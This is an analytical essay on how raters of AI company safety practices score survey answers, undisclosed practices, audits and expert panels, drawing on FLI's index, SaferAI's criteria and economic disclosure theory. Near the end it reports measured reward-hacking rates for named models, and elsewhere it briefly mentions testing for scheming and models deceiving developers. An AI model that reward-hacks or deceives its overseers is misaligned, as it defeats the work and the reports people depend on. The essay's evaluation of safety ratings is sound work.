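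Part of Meta's gain comes from the full marks FLI gave it for protecting employees who report violations of its safety framework. Meta ticked the survey box saying its policy covers such reports, but it also said in the survey that it was still developing the protocol for reporting violations. Outsiders can't resolve this by reading the policy, because Meta publishes only a summary.

Scores based on answers also depend on who reads the answers. Google chose "No changes since last year" for the whistleblowing section in 2026, yet its score rose from 4.9 to 5.6. On the item for anonymous two-way communication between an employee and the investigators, FLI cut the scores of Google, OpenAI and Meta from 10 to 0 between the two editions. Policies may have changed in ways the survey doesn't record, but for Google at least, it's more likely that the scorers interpreted similar evidence differently.

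None of this changed the domain grades much. Google DeepMind got a C- for Governance & Accountability in both editions, and Meta went from a D to a D+.

### Credit for answering at all

FLI also counts participation in its survey as one of ten indicators in the Information Sharing domain. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) lists comprehensive engagement with the survey among the reasons OpenAI finished ahead of Google DeepMind.

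Answering has a small direct effect on a company's overall score. Suppose a reviewer weights the domain's ten indicators equally and gives an A (4.0) for answering and an F (0) for not answering. Answering then adds 0.4 points to the domain score and, since the domain is a sixth of the total, about 0.07 to the overall score. But small differences sometimes decide a ranking. In Summer 2026, Z.ai, which answered, scored 0.88, and Alibaba Cloud, which didn't, scored 0.87.

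In both of the last two editions, the five companies that answered had the five highest overall scores. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth when it started answering, and xAI fell from fourth to seventh when it stopped. The participation indicator can't explain most of this, since xAI lost 0.52 points. More likely, openness and better practice tend to go together, and the answers gave reviewers more to reward in several domains. xAI kept some of what it had gained from answering, because FLI reused xAI's Winter 2025 answers to score its whistleblowing policy, which got 1.0 in both editions.

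Rewarding participation can be justified, because being willing to answer an outsider's questions is a form of transparency and companies need some incentive to reply. But a company that answers well gets credit twice, once for the answers and once for replying, and FLI is rewarding cooperation with FLI. A company might refuse because it distrusts an organisation that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. The G7's Hiroshima AI Process is a more neutral test. Companies fill in a long questionnaire about their safety practices, and the OECD publishes the replies. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have taken part, and FLI counts participation as a separate indicator.

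### What an auditor could see

Brundage and colleagues argue that transparency alone can't justify trust in frontier developers, because many important details are legitimately confidential and require expertise to interpret. They propose frontier AI auditing, in which independent experts get deep access to non-public information, verify the company's safety and security claims, and evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. The auditors would look at the whole company, including models it uses only internally.

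Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) because audits can differ greatly in how much they reveal. Their estimates of cost and timing date from January 2026, and they describe the costs as very uncertain.

| Level | What the auditor gets | What the audit can catch | What it can miss | Cost and readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks or a few months of testing, with safety filters on or off; written statements from the company | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documentation | Gaps between documentation and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000; possible now |
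| AAL-2, moderate | Months of work with samples of logs, decision records and staff interviews | Negligence; selective reporting of favourable test results | Problems outside the samples; hidden training runs | $1 million or more; early to mid-2026, with investment |
| AAL-3, high | Years of access to all models, staff and safety decisions | Most concealment, including undisclosed major training runs | Tampered monitoring equipment; collusion between several parties | Several million dollars a year; possibly early 2027 |
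| AAL-4, very high | Continuous checks on hardware and surprise inspections by separate teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways of evading detection | Several million dollars a year; possibly late 2027 |

Brundage and colleagues want every frontier developer to start with AAL-1 and the leaders to move up to AAL-2 soon. AAL-4 is for cases where even a hostile government would need to be able to trust the result, such as an agreement between the United States and China.

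The biggest step for a rater is from AAL-1 to AAL-2. At AAL-1, the auditor tests the model but accepts most of what the company says about its organisation without checking it, much as FLI does with its survey. At AAL-2, the auditor reruns some of the company's own tests and checks whether people followed the rules. Brundage and colleagues give the example of an auditor concluding that a company followed its release procedure for a particular model. A system card can't establish that, because the company writes it. A rater therefore shouldn't record only that a company "had an audit", because one audit may amount to three weeks of testing and another to months inside the company.

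Confidential access has its own biases, and some are visible in the outside testing that companies describe in FLI's survey. Testers need OpenAI's approval to publish anything specific about the period before a release, and OpenAI has the final say over what goes into its system cards. METR did publish a report after OpenAI reviewed it, and said it had not changed its conclusions as a result. Of the groups it works with, OpenAI named only METR and the American and British government institutes as having no financial ties to it. Google DeepMind pays its testers, and says the payments don't depend on what they find.

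An auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to go easy on the company. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to disclose their financial relationships, wait before moving between auditing and industry, and work under standard terms so that companies can't shop around for a lenient one. At AAL-3, someone other than the company would have to fund the audit. They also propose a body to oversee auditors, modelled on the one that supervises the auditors of American public companies. Some contributors to the proposal work at organisations such as Apollo Research, which already tests models for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta and could gain from more auditing. That is a reason to examine their cost estimates and timetable carefully, but it doesn't weaken the argument for access.

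Raters are unlikely to do such audits themselves. An AAL-1 audit of all nine companies in FLI's index would cost $2.7–5.4 million at these prices, and FLI publishes about twice a year. More realistically, someone else would do the audits and raters would use the published findings.

### Evidence that the law will produce

New laws will give governments much more information than they give the public. The Future of Life Institute's 2026 grading sheets set out the relevant duties from three American state laws and the EU's Code of Practice, some of which are not yet in force.

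- California's SB 53 gives a company 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.
- New York's RAISE Act shortens the normal deadline to 72 hours and keeps the 24-hour rule.
- Illinois's SB 315, like SB 53, protects employees who report catastrophic risks to the authorities and requires an anonymous channel inside the company. It also requires independent audits.
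- The EU Code asks companies to report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, with updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the problem.

The incident reports go to authorities, so a rater will learn about them only if the authority or the company publishes something. The definitions are also narrow. In California and New York, a loss of control over a model counts as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury. The other categories are harm from a catastrophic risk, a breach of model weights that injures or kills someone, and a model that deceives its developer in a way that shows materially higher catastrophic risk. A test in which an AI agent broke into another company's network but hurt nobody might not qualify. Employees' reports will mostly stay with the company or with officials, which is necessary to protect the people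 who make them.

The laws can still add to the public record indirectly, because companies write policies to comply with them. Anthropic has published a compliance framework that describes how it detects and reports incidents under California and EU law. Meta told FLI it was developing a protocol that covers any "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety", which is the wording of the California and Illinois laws. SB 315's audits may be the most useful of these sources for raters, depending on how deep they go and how much of their findings the public may read.

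Companies that sign the EU Code agree to include a model's system prompt, the standing instructions that shape its behaviour, in a report for the EU's AI Office. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both signed, but FLI's grading sheets record no transparency from either company on system prompts, because neither publishes them for its deployed models. A regulator could therefore hold the evidence that a company loses marks for not publishing. FLI's mark would still be correct, since FLI grades what the public can see.

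### Checkable or deep?

Public evidence is enough for promises that anyone can check, such as releasing a system card with a model. A secret audit would add little and would leave readers unable to dispute the score. But a rating that relies on a company's own account of its security, its internal use of models and who can stop a release is easy to check but leaves out much of what matters most.

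Survey answers are a useful compromise if readers can tell them apart from documents, which they can't currently do from the score alone. FLI gave Google's unpublished whistleblowing policy 5.6 for quality and OpenAI's published one 5.4, and it records the difference in openness under another indicator. A rater could reserve the highest marks for policies that outsiders can read, or print two scores, one based only on public documents and one that includes what the company supplied. Printing two scores is better because it shows how much of a company's rating depends on what it told the rater.

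Audit findings need a similar label for readers who can't see the evidence. It should state what level of access the auditor had, who paid for the audit, and whether the company could change the report before publication. Companies could disclose all this without revealing anything about how they protect their models.

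## How should a rater score a practice nobody outside has seen?

Some practices stay hidden even after a rater has read every document and sent out a questionnaire. The rater still has to enter something for them, and can choose among five non-disclosure rules:

- Score the practice as zero, as if the company didn't do it.
- Leave the item out of that company's average.
- Impute a score, which means filling the gap with an estimate, usually the average for similar companies that did disclose.
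- Report a range that runs from the worst case to the best.
- Drop the indicator for every company.

### One company, five results

A hypothetical rating gives a company one point for each of ten practices it does well. Company A has disclosed four practices and does all four well, but outsiders know nothing about the other six. Company B has disclosed all ten and does seven well, including three of the four that A disclosed.

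| Rule | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Score zero | 4/10 = 40% | 7/10 = 70% |
| Leave the items out | 4/4 = 100% | 70% |
| Impute, if similar companies do half of the six well | (4 + 3)/10 = 70% | 70% |
| Report a range | 40% to 100% | 70% |
| Drop the six items for everyone | 4/4 = 100% | 3/4 = 75% |

Neither company changes from one row to the next, yet B leads by 30 points if the rater scores gaps as zero and trails by 30 if the rater leaves them out. Most of the rules differ only in what they assume about the unknown items:

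$$S = \frac{k + p\,u}{n}$$

Here *n* is the number of practices, *k* is the number the company is known to do well, *u* is the number of unknown ones, and *p* is the share of the unknown ones that the rater assumes the company does well. Scoring unknown practices as zero sets *p* to 0, and the imputation in the example sets it to 0.5. Reporting a range gives the results for *p* = 0 and *p* = 1.

Leaving out undisclosed items gives the same result as setting *p* to the company's success rate on the items it disclosed. A succeeded on all four of its disclosed items, so its *p* is 1. The rater has in effect assumed that the practices A didn't disclose are as good as the ones it did, although A chose which to disclose.

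### The argument that silence is evidence

The case for setting *p* near zero comes from economics. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagined a seller of boxes that hold between zero and 100 apples. The seller knows how many are in each box and can't lie, but can say as little as he likes. If he promises at least six apples, a buyer should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have earned more by promising seven. By the same reasoning, a buyer should conclude that a box with a blank label is empty. A seller who knows that buyers think this way does best to print the true number.

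Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and may conceal any of them but can't misreport them. The buyer assumes that anything withheld is unfavourable, so the salesman gains nothing by withholding it.

Grossman showed that this happens even with a monopolist whom buyers have never dealt with, but the reasoning is easy to follow with several companies. Suppose five companies' handling of some risk deserves 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 points. If none of them discloses anything, a reader can only give each the average, 60. The companies at 80 and 100 would score higher by disclosing, so they do. The average for the silent companies is now 40, so the company at 60 discloses as well. The remaining two average 30, so the company at 40 discloses too. Only the worst company is still silent, and readers can work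 out its score anyway.

AI developers are a long way from that outcome. When Stelling and colleagues scored twelve safety frameworks, seven got 0% for internal audit involvement, and the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was also 0%. Either most of these companies really lack such arrangements, or the argument doesn't fully apply to them.

### Testing the premises on AI developers

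The argument holds only if the company knows how good its practice is, its statements are truthful and easy to check, and it loses nothing by making them. The company must also benefit when readers think better of it, and readers must notice what it leaves out and assume the worst.

Security details are the clearest case where disclosure can do harm. A company that published how it guards its model weights would be helping thieves, so good and bad companies both keep quiet, and a rater can learn little from their silence. Grossman's apples suggest a partial solution, because a label can state a minimum without describing the contents. A company could say that it meets at least a certain level on a published security scale. Google DeepMind's framework does something similar, and the reviewers for the Future of Life Institute credited it for tying its safeguards to security levels from RAND,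 a research organisation. Someone still has to check the claim. Grossman gives the example of a doctor who calls himself the best ulcer doctor in the world, which is easy to say and almost impossible to verify. An auditor could confirm a security level without publishing the details, so a company has a good excuse for hiding its methods but a weaker one for not stating a level.

Legal liability also makes disclosure costly, especially for companies that are more likely to break their commitments. Suppose one company thinks it has a 2% chance of breaking a particular commitment in its framework and another thinks it has a 40% chance. At the maximum fine of $1 million under California's SB 53, the commitment costs the first company an expected $20,000 and the second $400,000. Grossman makes a related argument about warranties. When buyers can't check quality, a seller can promise to pay if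 the product breaks, and buyers should suspect a seller who offers less than full cover. On this view, refusing to make a commitment suggests that a company thinks it may not keep it.

The inference gets weaker if companies can't predict what a court will count as a violation, and SB 53 leaves this unclear. A careful company may then follow its lawyers' advice to keep its framework vague. Fear of lawsuits can also make companies disclose too much. Grossman warned that broad disclosure laws lead sellers to publish an enormous amount of material, some of it irrelevant, until disclosure no longer reveals which sellers are good.

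Disclosure is most burdensome for small companies, since writing a detailed framework takes up a larger share of their staff's time. Grossman says that his result fails when disclosure is costly, and he asks readers to treat its policy implications with extreme caution. To see how it fails, suppose the quality of a practice is spread evenly from 0 to 100 across companies, and disclosing it is as bad for a company as losing *c* points of reputation. A company will disclose only if its quality minus *c* is higher than the average quality of the silent companies. Companies below 2*c* therefore stay silent, and their average quality is *c*. If *c* is 10, only companies below 20 are silent, and 10 is a fair score for silence. If *c* is 30, every company below 60 is silent, and the fair score is 30.

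So failing to disclose a practice should count less against a company for which disclosure is expensive. Stelling and colleagues gave the start-ups Magic and Cohere 11% and 8%, and some of the gap between them and the leaders may come from the cost of documentation. No one has measured this cost, *c*, so the size of its effect is unknown. The calculation also assumes that a company cares what the reader thinks. Chinese developers have a different audience, the regulators with whom they file their algorithms and security assessments. The Future of Life Institute suggests that this may partly explain why they publish few voluntary safety commitments.

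Milgrom's main model also assumes that the buyer can tell when the salesman is concealing something. Someone who reads a single framework usually can't, because nothing in it shows that a chapter on internal audit is missing. Milgrom separately considered a buyer who can take in only a few facts. The salesman then reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer should assume that each unreported fact is no better than the worst one reported. A system card always leaves something out, so this is a useful way to read one.

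A rater's checklist largely solves the problem of unnoticed omissions because it tells readers what to look for. With SaferAI's 65 criteria, for example, a missing chapter shows up as a score of 0%. But a checklist can't reveal a gap that its designers didn't think of, and it may cover a practice that the company itself has never examined. A developer that hasn't tested whether its safeguards work has no bad result to hide, but a rater can reasonably mark it down for skipping the test.

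### What raters do about the gaps

SaferAI gives a company zero for a practice its framework doesn't mention and 10% if the framework barely acknowledges it. The rule is less strict in a few places. Where companies can reach the same goal in different ways, Stelling and colleagues may take the higher of two scores, so a company that doesn't describe strong testing of its own can still get full marks for commissioning it from outsiders.

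A score of zero may be a defensible description of a document that doesn't mention a practice, but it can be a badly wrong estimate of what the company does. A rater who had only public documents and scored every unmentioned practice as zero would have given Google DeepMind's unpublished whistleblowing policy 0 out of 10, whereas FLI, which had the company's survey answers, gave it 5.6. Raters could calibrate this rule by checking how previously silent companies scored once the evidence came out. If those companies usually turned out to be mediocre, a low score above zero would be more accurate.

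Raters have handled the protection of model weights in different ways. Wang and colleagues gave most companies zero for it in the White House study. SaferAI grades what each framework promises about information security. The Future of Life Institute left the subject out for all companies and looks instead at how they assess the cyber risks of their own models. That is a poor substitute, because testing whether a model can break into other people's computers doesn't show whether a thief could break into the company's computers.

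FLI states this omission openly, and inventing a score would have been worse. But weight security matters a great deal, because anyone who steals a model can run it without the company's filters and monitoring. Including it could also change a company's grade. Anthropic's six domain scores add up to about 15.96, which gives an overall score of 2.66, a C+. If weight security were a seventh domain, counted equally, an F would lower the overall score to 2.28, a C, and an A would raise it to 2.85, a B-.

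FLI says it is hard to tell a company that hides its safety work from one that doesn't do it, because companies control what they disclose. It therefore chose indicators for which it could find meaningful differences between companies. This makes the grades easier to support with evidence, but it limits the index to what outsiders can see, and the most dangerous weaknesses may be elsewhere.

For some questions, a rater can collect the evidence itself. Gray Swan tests models directly for its tracker, which iAfrica describes as an attempt to centralise independent evaluations. Rates of reward hacking, where a model exploits a loophole to score well without really doing the task, ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gray Swan needed no disclosure from either company to measure these rates.

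### No policy and no scandal

FLI's reviewers had no rule for missing evidence, and they disagreed about whether DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral deserved any credit for having no reported retaliation. None of the three had a whistleblowing policy the reviewers could assess, and all three got an F for Governance & Accountability. Alibaba Cloud got a higher grade, a D-, even though the reviewers cited a documented case of retaliation against someone who had reported a sexual assault. The domain also covers a company's legal structure, so whistleblowing doesn't explain the whole difference.

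FLI keeps individual grades confidential, but its published figures suggest that some reviewers gave credit in domains where the final grade was an F. Z.ai's overall score of 0.88 means its six domain averages add up to about 5.3. If FLI rounds down, as it seems to, the company's C-, D and D account for at most 4.3 of that, so the averages behind its three Fs, one of them for governance, must add up to at least about 1.

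The disagreement is easier to settle if raters treat a missing policy separately from a lack of reported incidents. A lack of reports is stronger evidence when outsiders would probably have heard about an incident. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that a company retaliates against whistleblowers, and a 10% chance that retaliation there would make the news. Hearing nothing lowers the reader's estimate from 50% to about 47%. If retaliation had a 60% chance of making the news, hearing nothing would lower the estimate to about 29%. For companies with few employees or little press coverage, a clean record is therefore very weak evidence that they don't retaliate.

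A missing policy is stronger evidence than a missing scandal, because companies have reasons to advertise a policy and reasons to conceal a scandal. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that two-thirds of companies with a good policy publish it or describe it to a rater, and that companies without one stay silent. A reader who initially thought a company had a 50% chance of having a good policy should lower that to 25% if the company is silent. The reviewers who found little to evaluate were right about the track record, but the missing policies could still justify a low grade.

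### Measuring disclosure itself

In an index of disclosure, zero is the correct score for silence. The Foundation Model Transparency Index awards points for what companies publish, so a company that says nothing about its training data earns no points for that item, however carefully it chose the data. The rater doesn't have to guess about hidden practices. Readers who treat the result as a safety score are mistaken. Releasing a model's weights doesn't guarantee a good transparency score, as Exame points out, since Meta and DeepSeek both release weights and scored low.

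FLI's index mixes measures of practice with measures of disclosure. It describes its Risk Assessment domain as covering assessments that companies have carried out, but one of the domain's six indicators rates how openly a company discloses its elicitation strategy, the methods it uses to bring out everything a model can do during a test. A company that elicits well but reports briefly can therefore lose marks in this domain.

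A rater can reasonably give undisclosed practices a lower score. Outsiders can't judge a test without knowing how the company ran it, so a test with undisclosed conditions is worth less to them. For some practices, such as reporting incidents to the public, disclosure is the practice itself. But disclosure is only indirect evidence of how well a company monitors its systems internally or protects its weights, so a rater should label those scores as estimates.

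### What each rule encourages

A company that cares about its score will disclose a practice only if this earns a better score than silence, so different rules for scoring undisclosed practices encourage different behaviour.

| Rule | If the hidden practice is good | If the hidden practice is poor |
|---|---|---|
| Score zero | Disclosing it raises the score | Admitting it changes nothing |
| Leave the item out | Disclosing it helps only if it beats the company's current average | Hiding it protects the score |
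| Impute | Disclosing it helps only if it beats the average for similar companies | Hiding it raises the score |
| Report a range | Disclosing it raises the bottom of the range | Admitting it lowers the top |
| Drop the indicator | Disclosing it changes nothing | Admitting it changes nothing |

Leaving undisclosed practices out of the score is the easiest rule to exploit. A company that discloses ten practices and does four of them well scores 40%, and it can raise that to 100% by deleting everything it has published about the other six.

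Imputing can cause a subtler problem by reversing the process in Grossman's argument. Suppose the five companies at 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 all disclose, and the rater gives any silent company the average of those that do. That average is 60, so the companies at 20 and 40 gain by going silent. The average of the remaining three is 80, so the company at 60 goes silent too. That raises the average to 90, and the company at 80 stops disclosing. In the end only the best company still discloses, and the rater gives the other four 100. Real companies wouldn't react so neatly, but a rater who imputes should at least use a figure well below the average for companies that disclose.

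If a rater drops an indicator whenever one company won't disclose it, the most secretive company can decide what everyone else is graded on. In the ten-practice example, the rater would drop four practices that B did well and had disclosed, because A did not disclose them.

Scoring undisclosed practices as zero gives companies the strongest reason to publish good ones, but it also encourages them to add a sentence about every item on the rater's list, even if they do little in practice, and gives them no reason to admit a weakness. In its framework, Cohere rejects nuclear and radiological risks as categories to monitor because it considers research on them too immature. Stelling and colleagues gave it 10% or less for documenting why it excluded risks, so its explanation earned little more than silence would have. A poor explanation may deserve a low score, but this one still gave readers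 useful information. A separate disclosure score would let a rater reward such candour without raising the score for the practice itself.

Ranges show most accurately what the rater knows, but they give up a clear ranking. A's range of 40% to 100% contains B's 70%, so a reader can't tell which company is ahead. Some raters think that is too much to give up. Stein-Perlman (2025), in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, again played down his own numbers, but when a commenter asked why the site had so many, he replied that they conveyed a lot of real information and that more conservative alternatives would not. Another reader objected to percentages based on guesswork and asked what a score of 37% was supposed to mean. A range at least has a clear meaning, because its width shows how much of the score depends on things nobody outside has seen.

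A rater can use different rules for different practices. If information is easy and safe to disclose and easy to check, such as a whistleblowing policy or the name of the executive responsible for risk, it is fair to give a score of zero for not disclosing it, once the company has had a chance to reply. For weight security, a range of scores is better until an auditor confirms at least a minimum level. The rater should publish the rule for each indicator before collecting evidence, so that companies know how silence will affect their scores and the rater can't choose a rule after seeing whom it favours.

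## Should experts' judgment or fixed criteria decide the grade?

FLI has a panel of experts turn the evidence into grades. SaferAI instead applies the same weighted criteria to every company, but this also requires judgment, because someone has to decide how well a company's framework meets each criterion. FLI's reviewers make a few large judgments after seeing the evidence on every company, while SaferAI's researchers make hundreds of small ones and combine them using weights they chose beforehand.

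### How FLI's panel works

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) chose seven reviewers for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest. The reviewers were volunteers, according to FLI's two-page summary. They include Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, Yi Zeng, who runs a Beijing institute for AI safety, and Sneha Revanur, who founded the youth advocacy group Encode. On 3 June 2026, FLI sent them the companies' survey answers and its grading sheets, which fill about 85 pages of the published report. Each reviewer gave every company a single letter grade in each domain that matched their expertise, and could add a short justification. The reviewers chose their own weights for the indicators, and FLI averaged their grades.

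FLI keeps the individual grades confidential and publishes some of the comments without names. This lets reviewers give a low grade to a company whose research funding or model access they may want later. It also hides how much the reviewers disagreed. A domain score of 2.0, a C, could come from four reviewers who all gave a C, or from two who gave an A and two who gave an F.

Each sheet ends with a scale that describes the letter grades. For Risk Assessment, a C means "Partial assessments; uneven validity or elicitation; little external input; serious harms mostly controlled." Each letter therefore covers four things, and a company can be good at one and bad at another. One reviewer credited Anthropic with strong tests for scheming and for the ability to do AI research autonomously, which suggests an A or a B. The panel also remarked that Anthropic had no independent audit and little outside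 testing, which suggests a C. The scale has no rule for weighing these against each other, and Anthropic got a C+. The last item, control of serious harms, also fits this domain poorly, because a company with excellent tests might discover a serious danger that it can't yet control.

The Current Harms sheet covers nine indicators for each of nine companies. A reviewer has to reduce these 81 entries, some of which are whole sets of benchmark results, to nine letter grades.

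A panel of experts can question the assumptions behind the evidence. One reviewer objected that companies define dangerous capabilities too narrowly and don't explain how they choose which risks to test for. Another rejected interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, as a main safety strategy, because detecting a problem doesn't prevent it. But FLI's indicator for technical safety research includes interpretability in the work that companies should get credit for. A reviewer who followed the indicator would reward research that a colleague considers inadequate. FLI concedes that reviewers' backgrounds shape their judgments and that letting them weight indicators freely makes grading less consistent.

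### SaferAI's checklists

Stelling and colleagues wrote a checklist for each of their 65 criteria. One criterion, for example, asks whether a company has at least described its risk tolerance, the most risk it is willing to accept. To meet it, a framework must set out a tolerance explicitly for each type of risk, though a described scenario will do instead of a number. The scorer then chooses one of seven marks:

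| Score | What the framework contains |
|---|---|
| 0% | No mention of the practice |
| 10% | A bare acknowledgement with almost no detail |
| 25% | Some signs of planning, but sparse information |
| 50% | A structured approach with important gaps |
| 75% | Substantial detail with minor gaps |
| 90% | Comprehensive detail, including unusual cases |
| 100% | The highest possible standard |

The steps are smaller at the ends of the scale because Stelling and colleagues thought it takes more precision to tell silence from a bare mention than to make distinctions in the middle.

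One researcher gave the initial scores for risk identification, risk analysis and risk treatment, and another gave those for governance. Two more then checked all the scores for sound reasoning and consistency between companies, and the team kept revising until few disagreements remained. The published reasons run to more than 100,000 words, or about 130 for each of the 780 scores.

After that, the arithmetic is mechanical. The Future of Life Institute's *Risk Identification*, a sheet from July 2025 that uses SaferAI's criteria, gives Anthropic 50% for covering the risks described in the literature and 10% for justifying the ones it left out. The two criteria have equal weight, so Anthropic's score for known risks is

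$$0.5 \times 50\% + 0.5 \times 10\% = 30\%$$

Known risks make up 40% of the risk identification score, unknown risks 20% and risk modelling 40%. Anthropic got 30% for known risks, 0% for unknown risks and 41% for risk modelling, so its total was 0.4 × 30 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.4 × 41 = 28.4, which the sheet rounds to 28%. The later paper by Stelling and colleagues gives it 26%.

With so many small judgments, a single disagreement has little effect. In the Future of Life Institute's *Risk Governance* (2025), Anthropic got 25% for naming a person responsible for each key risk, 0% for having a management risk committee, and 75% each for its go/no-go decisions and its escalation procedures. If another scorer had given 50% for the first item, the average of the four would have risen from 44% to 50%. But these items make up a quarter of the governance score, which is a quarter of the total, so Anthropic's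 overall score would have risen by only 0.4 points. Three disagreements of that size, all in the same direction, would exceed Anthropic's one-point lead over OpenAI in the later paper, if the weights are the same. Random differences mostly cancel out over 65 criteria, but a consistently generous or harsh scorer has a much larger effect because those differences add up.

### What a checklist rewards

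SaferAI scores whether a commitment is present, not how good it is, so its criteria can produce surprising results. In the Future of Life Institute's *Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), xAI got 57% for setting a risk tolerance and Anthropic got 7%. Three criteria covered whether the tolerance was defined in words, partly in numbers, and fully in numbers. xAI got 90%, 75% and 50% on them, while Anthropic got 25%, 0% and 0%. These scores were enough to put xAI ahead on the whole dimension, by 31% to 26%, even though few people would have expected it to manage risk more carefully than Anthropic.

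The result is partly defensible. A company that states a number gives outsiders something to hold it to, and Stelling and colleagues value explicit tolerances because they make any later weakening visible. Because xAI's draft had stated capability limits, outsiders could see the company drop them. In the later paper, every company scores below 25% for defining a risk tolerance. Still, the July sheet shows that a company can earn a high mark on a checklist for a promise that lasts only a few months. An expert might have asked whether the company had the staff and procedures to keep it.

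SaferAI's scale also relies partly on judgments of quality. Stelling and colleagues write that a 75% score means the approach demonstrates expertise, and a 90% score means implementation appears robust and mature. A scorer who has only the framework can't observe implementation, so the top marks partly depend on how convincing the text is, which favours companies with good writers.

### A rubric built for experts

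*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), by three researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposes something between a fixed checklist and experts' unguided judgment. The rubric has seven criteria, each with a few indicators to guide the grader (21 in total).

| Criterion | What the grader judges | One of its indicators |
|---|---|---|
| Credibility | Whether following the framework would keep risk acceptable | Empirical evidence that the measures work |
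| Robustness | Whether it allows for uncertainty | Safety margins |
| Feasibility | How hard the commitments are to meet | In-house competence |
| Compliance | How likely the company is to meet them | Incentives for staff to comply |
| Empowerment | Whether the responsible staff can do their job | Protection from interference by, say, the product team |
| Transparency | Whether outsiders can understand the commitments and the reasons for them | Stated rationales |
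| External scrutiny | Whether third parties examine the framework | Audits of its implementation |

Each of the seven criteria gets one of six grades, from A to F. The grade descriptions cover how far the framework meets the criterion, how much room for improvement remains, and whether the company's effort matches the stakes. A C, for instance, means the framework satisfies the core of the criterion but has notable room for improvement, and the company's effort falls just short of what the stakes warrant. Alaga and colleagues advise against combining the grades into one.

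The rubric covers whether the measures would work, which SaferAI leaves out. It also doesn't tie credibility to current best practice. Alaga and colleagues suggest that an ideal framework might rule out training any frontier model until someone can formally verify that it is safe. SaferAI's criteria come from established risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, so they would reward a detailed plan for managing the risks of training more readily than a short refusal to train.

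Stelling and colleagues object that a criterion such as robustness is vague because it leaves open which practices would satisfy it. Alaga and colleagues acknowledge that different graders may give inconsistent scores under their rubric, that its middle grades are hard to tell apart, and that few people know enough to use it. They illustrated the rubric with five invented frameworks and did not grade real ones, so their paper doesn't show how serious these problems are.

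*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* suggests three ways to use its rubric. In a survey, independent experts grade each criterion and explain their reasons, and the organiser reports the average and the spread. In a Delphi study, the experts first do the survey, then see the group's grades and an anonymous summary of everyone's reasons. They discuss these in a workshop and may change their grades. In an audit, the graders also get confidential information and interview staff.

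FLI's panel is closest to the survey. Alaga and colleagues would prefer more than 20 participants, but they doubt that so many qualified people would take part. The number matters because an average of a few opinions is unstable. Suppose reviewers' grades for the same company typically differ from the panel's average by 0.7 points, about two-thirds of a letter. The average of five reviewers would then have a standard error of about 0.31 (0.7 divided by the square root of 5), roughly the distance between a C and a C+. With 20 reviewers, it would be 0.16.

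A workshop would let FLI's reviewers catch factual mistakes and find out whether they disagree about the evidence or about what matters. But Alaga and colleagues point out that participants in Delphi studies may move towards the most prominent expert instead of the best argument. A textbook author on the panel would make that more likely. FLI could reduce the problem by publishing the spread of grades before and after the discussion.

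Evaluators can also grade companies against a standard written to guide developers. In April 2026, a group at UC Berkeley assessed Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta against high-priority practices for managing the risks of general-purpose AI. According to eWeek, the group found that the four companies followed the practices to varying degrees and called for better documentation and controls, especially in risk assessment and in managing models after release. The practices probably come from Berkeley's *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025), which has a companion document on testing the standard retrospectively. A company that scores badly can look up in the standard what it should have done, whereas Alaga and colleagues concede that their rubric shows companies what to improve but not how.

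### When different people grade different things

Some graders are stricter than others, and researchers who study exams call this difference severity. It causes trouble when different people grade different domains. Suppose a company's work deserves a 2.5 in both Information Sharing and Existential Safety:

| Domain | Deserved score | Graders | Published score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information Sharing | 2.5 | Two reviewers who mark 0.5 too high | 3.0 (B) |
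| Existential Safety | 2.5 | Two reviewers who mark 0.5 too low | 2.0 (C) |

FLI assigns domains to reviewers by expertise, and specialists in one field may mark harder than those in another. If harder marking were the only reason a company scored lower in Existential Safety, a reader would wrongly conclude that the company neglects it. FLI calls Existential Safety the weakest domain in the industry, and Anthropic got a D+ there and a B+ in Information Sharing. Harder marking is unlikely to explain all of that two-letter gap, but it could explain part of it.

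Strict reviewers distort comparisons less when the companies are graded in the same domain. A strict reviewer who grades all nine lowers their scores by about the same amount, so their order stays the same. The exception is at the bottom of the scale, because no company can score below an F. If two companies deserve 0.4 and 0.9, a reviewer who marks a full point too low gives both an F. Six of the nine companies got an F for Existential Safety, including Meta, which reviewers praised for starting to engage with the risks of frontier AI, and Mistral, which they criticised for dismissing those risks.

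A rater can estimate severity if the reviewers' assignments overlap. In the simplest model,

$$g = q - s + e$$

where *g* is the grade a reviewer gives, *q* is the grade the company deserves, *s* is the reviewer's severity, and *e* is everything else, including mistakes. If two reviewers grade the same nine companies on governance and one averages 1.5 while the other averages 2.0, the first is half a point stricter. FLI could use that difference to adjust the stricter reviewer's grades in domains that the other didn't grade.

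The adjustment assumes that a reviewer is equally strict in every domain, which may be wrong for experts. An alignment researcher might grade alignment harshly because she knows how much is missing, and grade corporate governance more kindly because she knows less about what is missing there. Correcting her alignment grades would then discard the expertise FLI chose her for. Publishing the adjusted and unadjusted scores together would be better than replacing one with the other.

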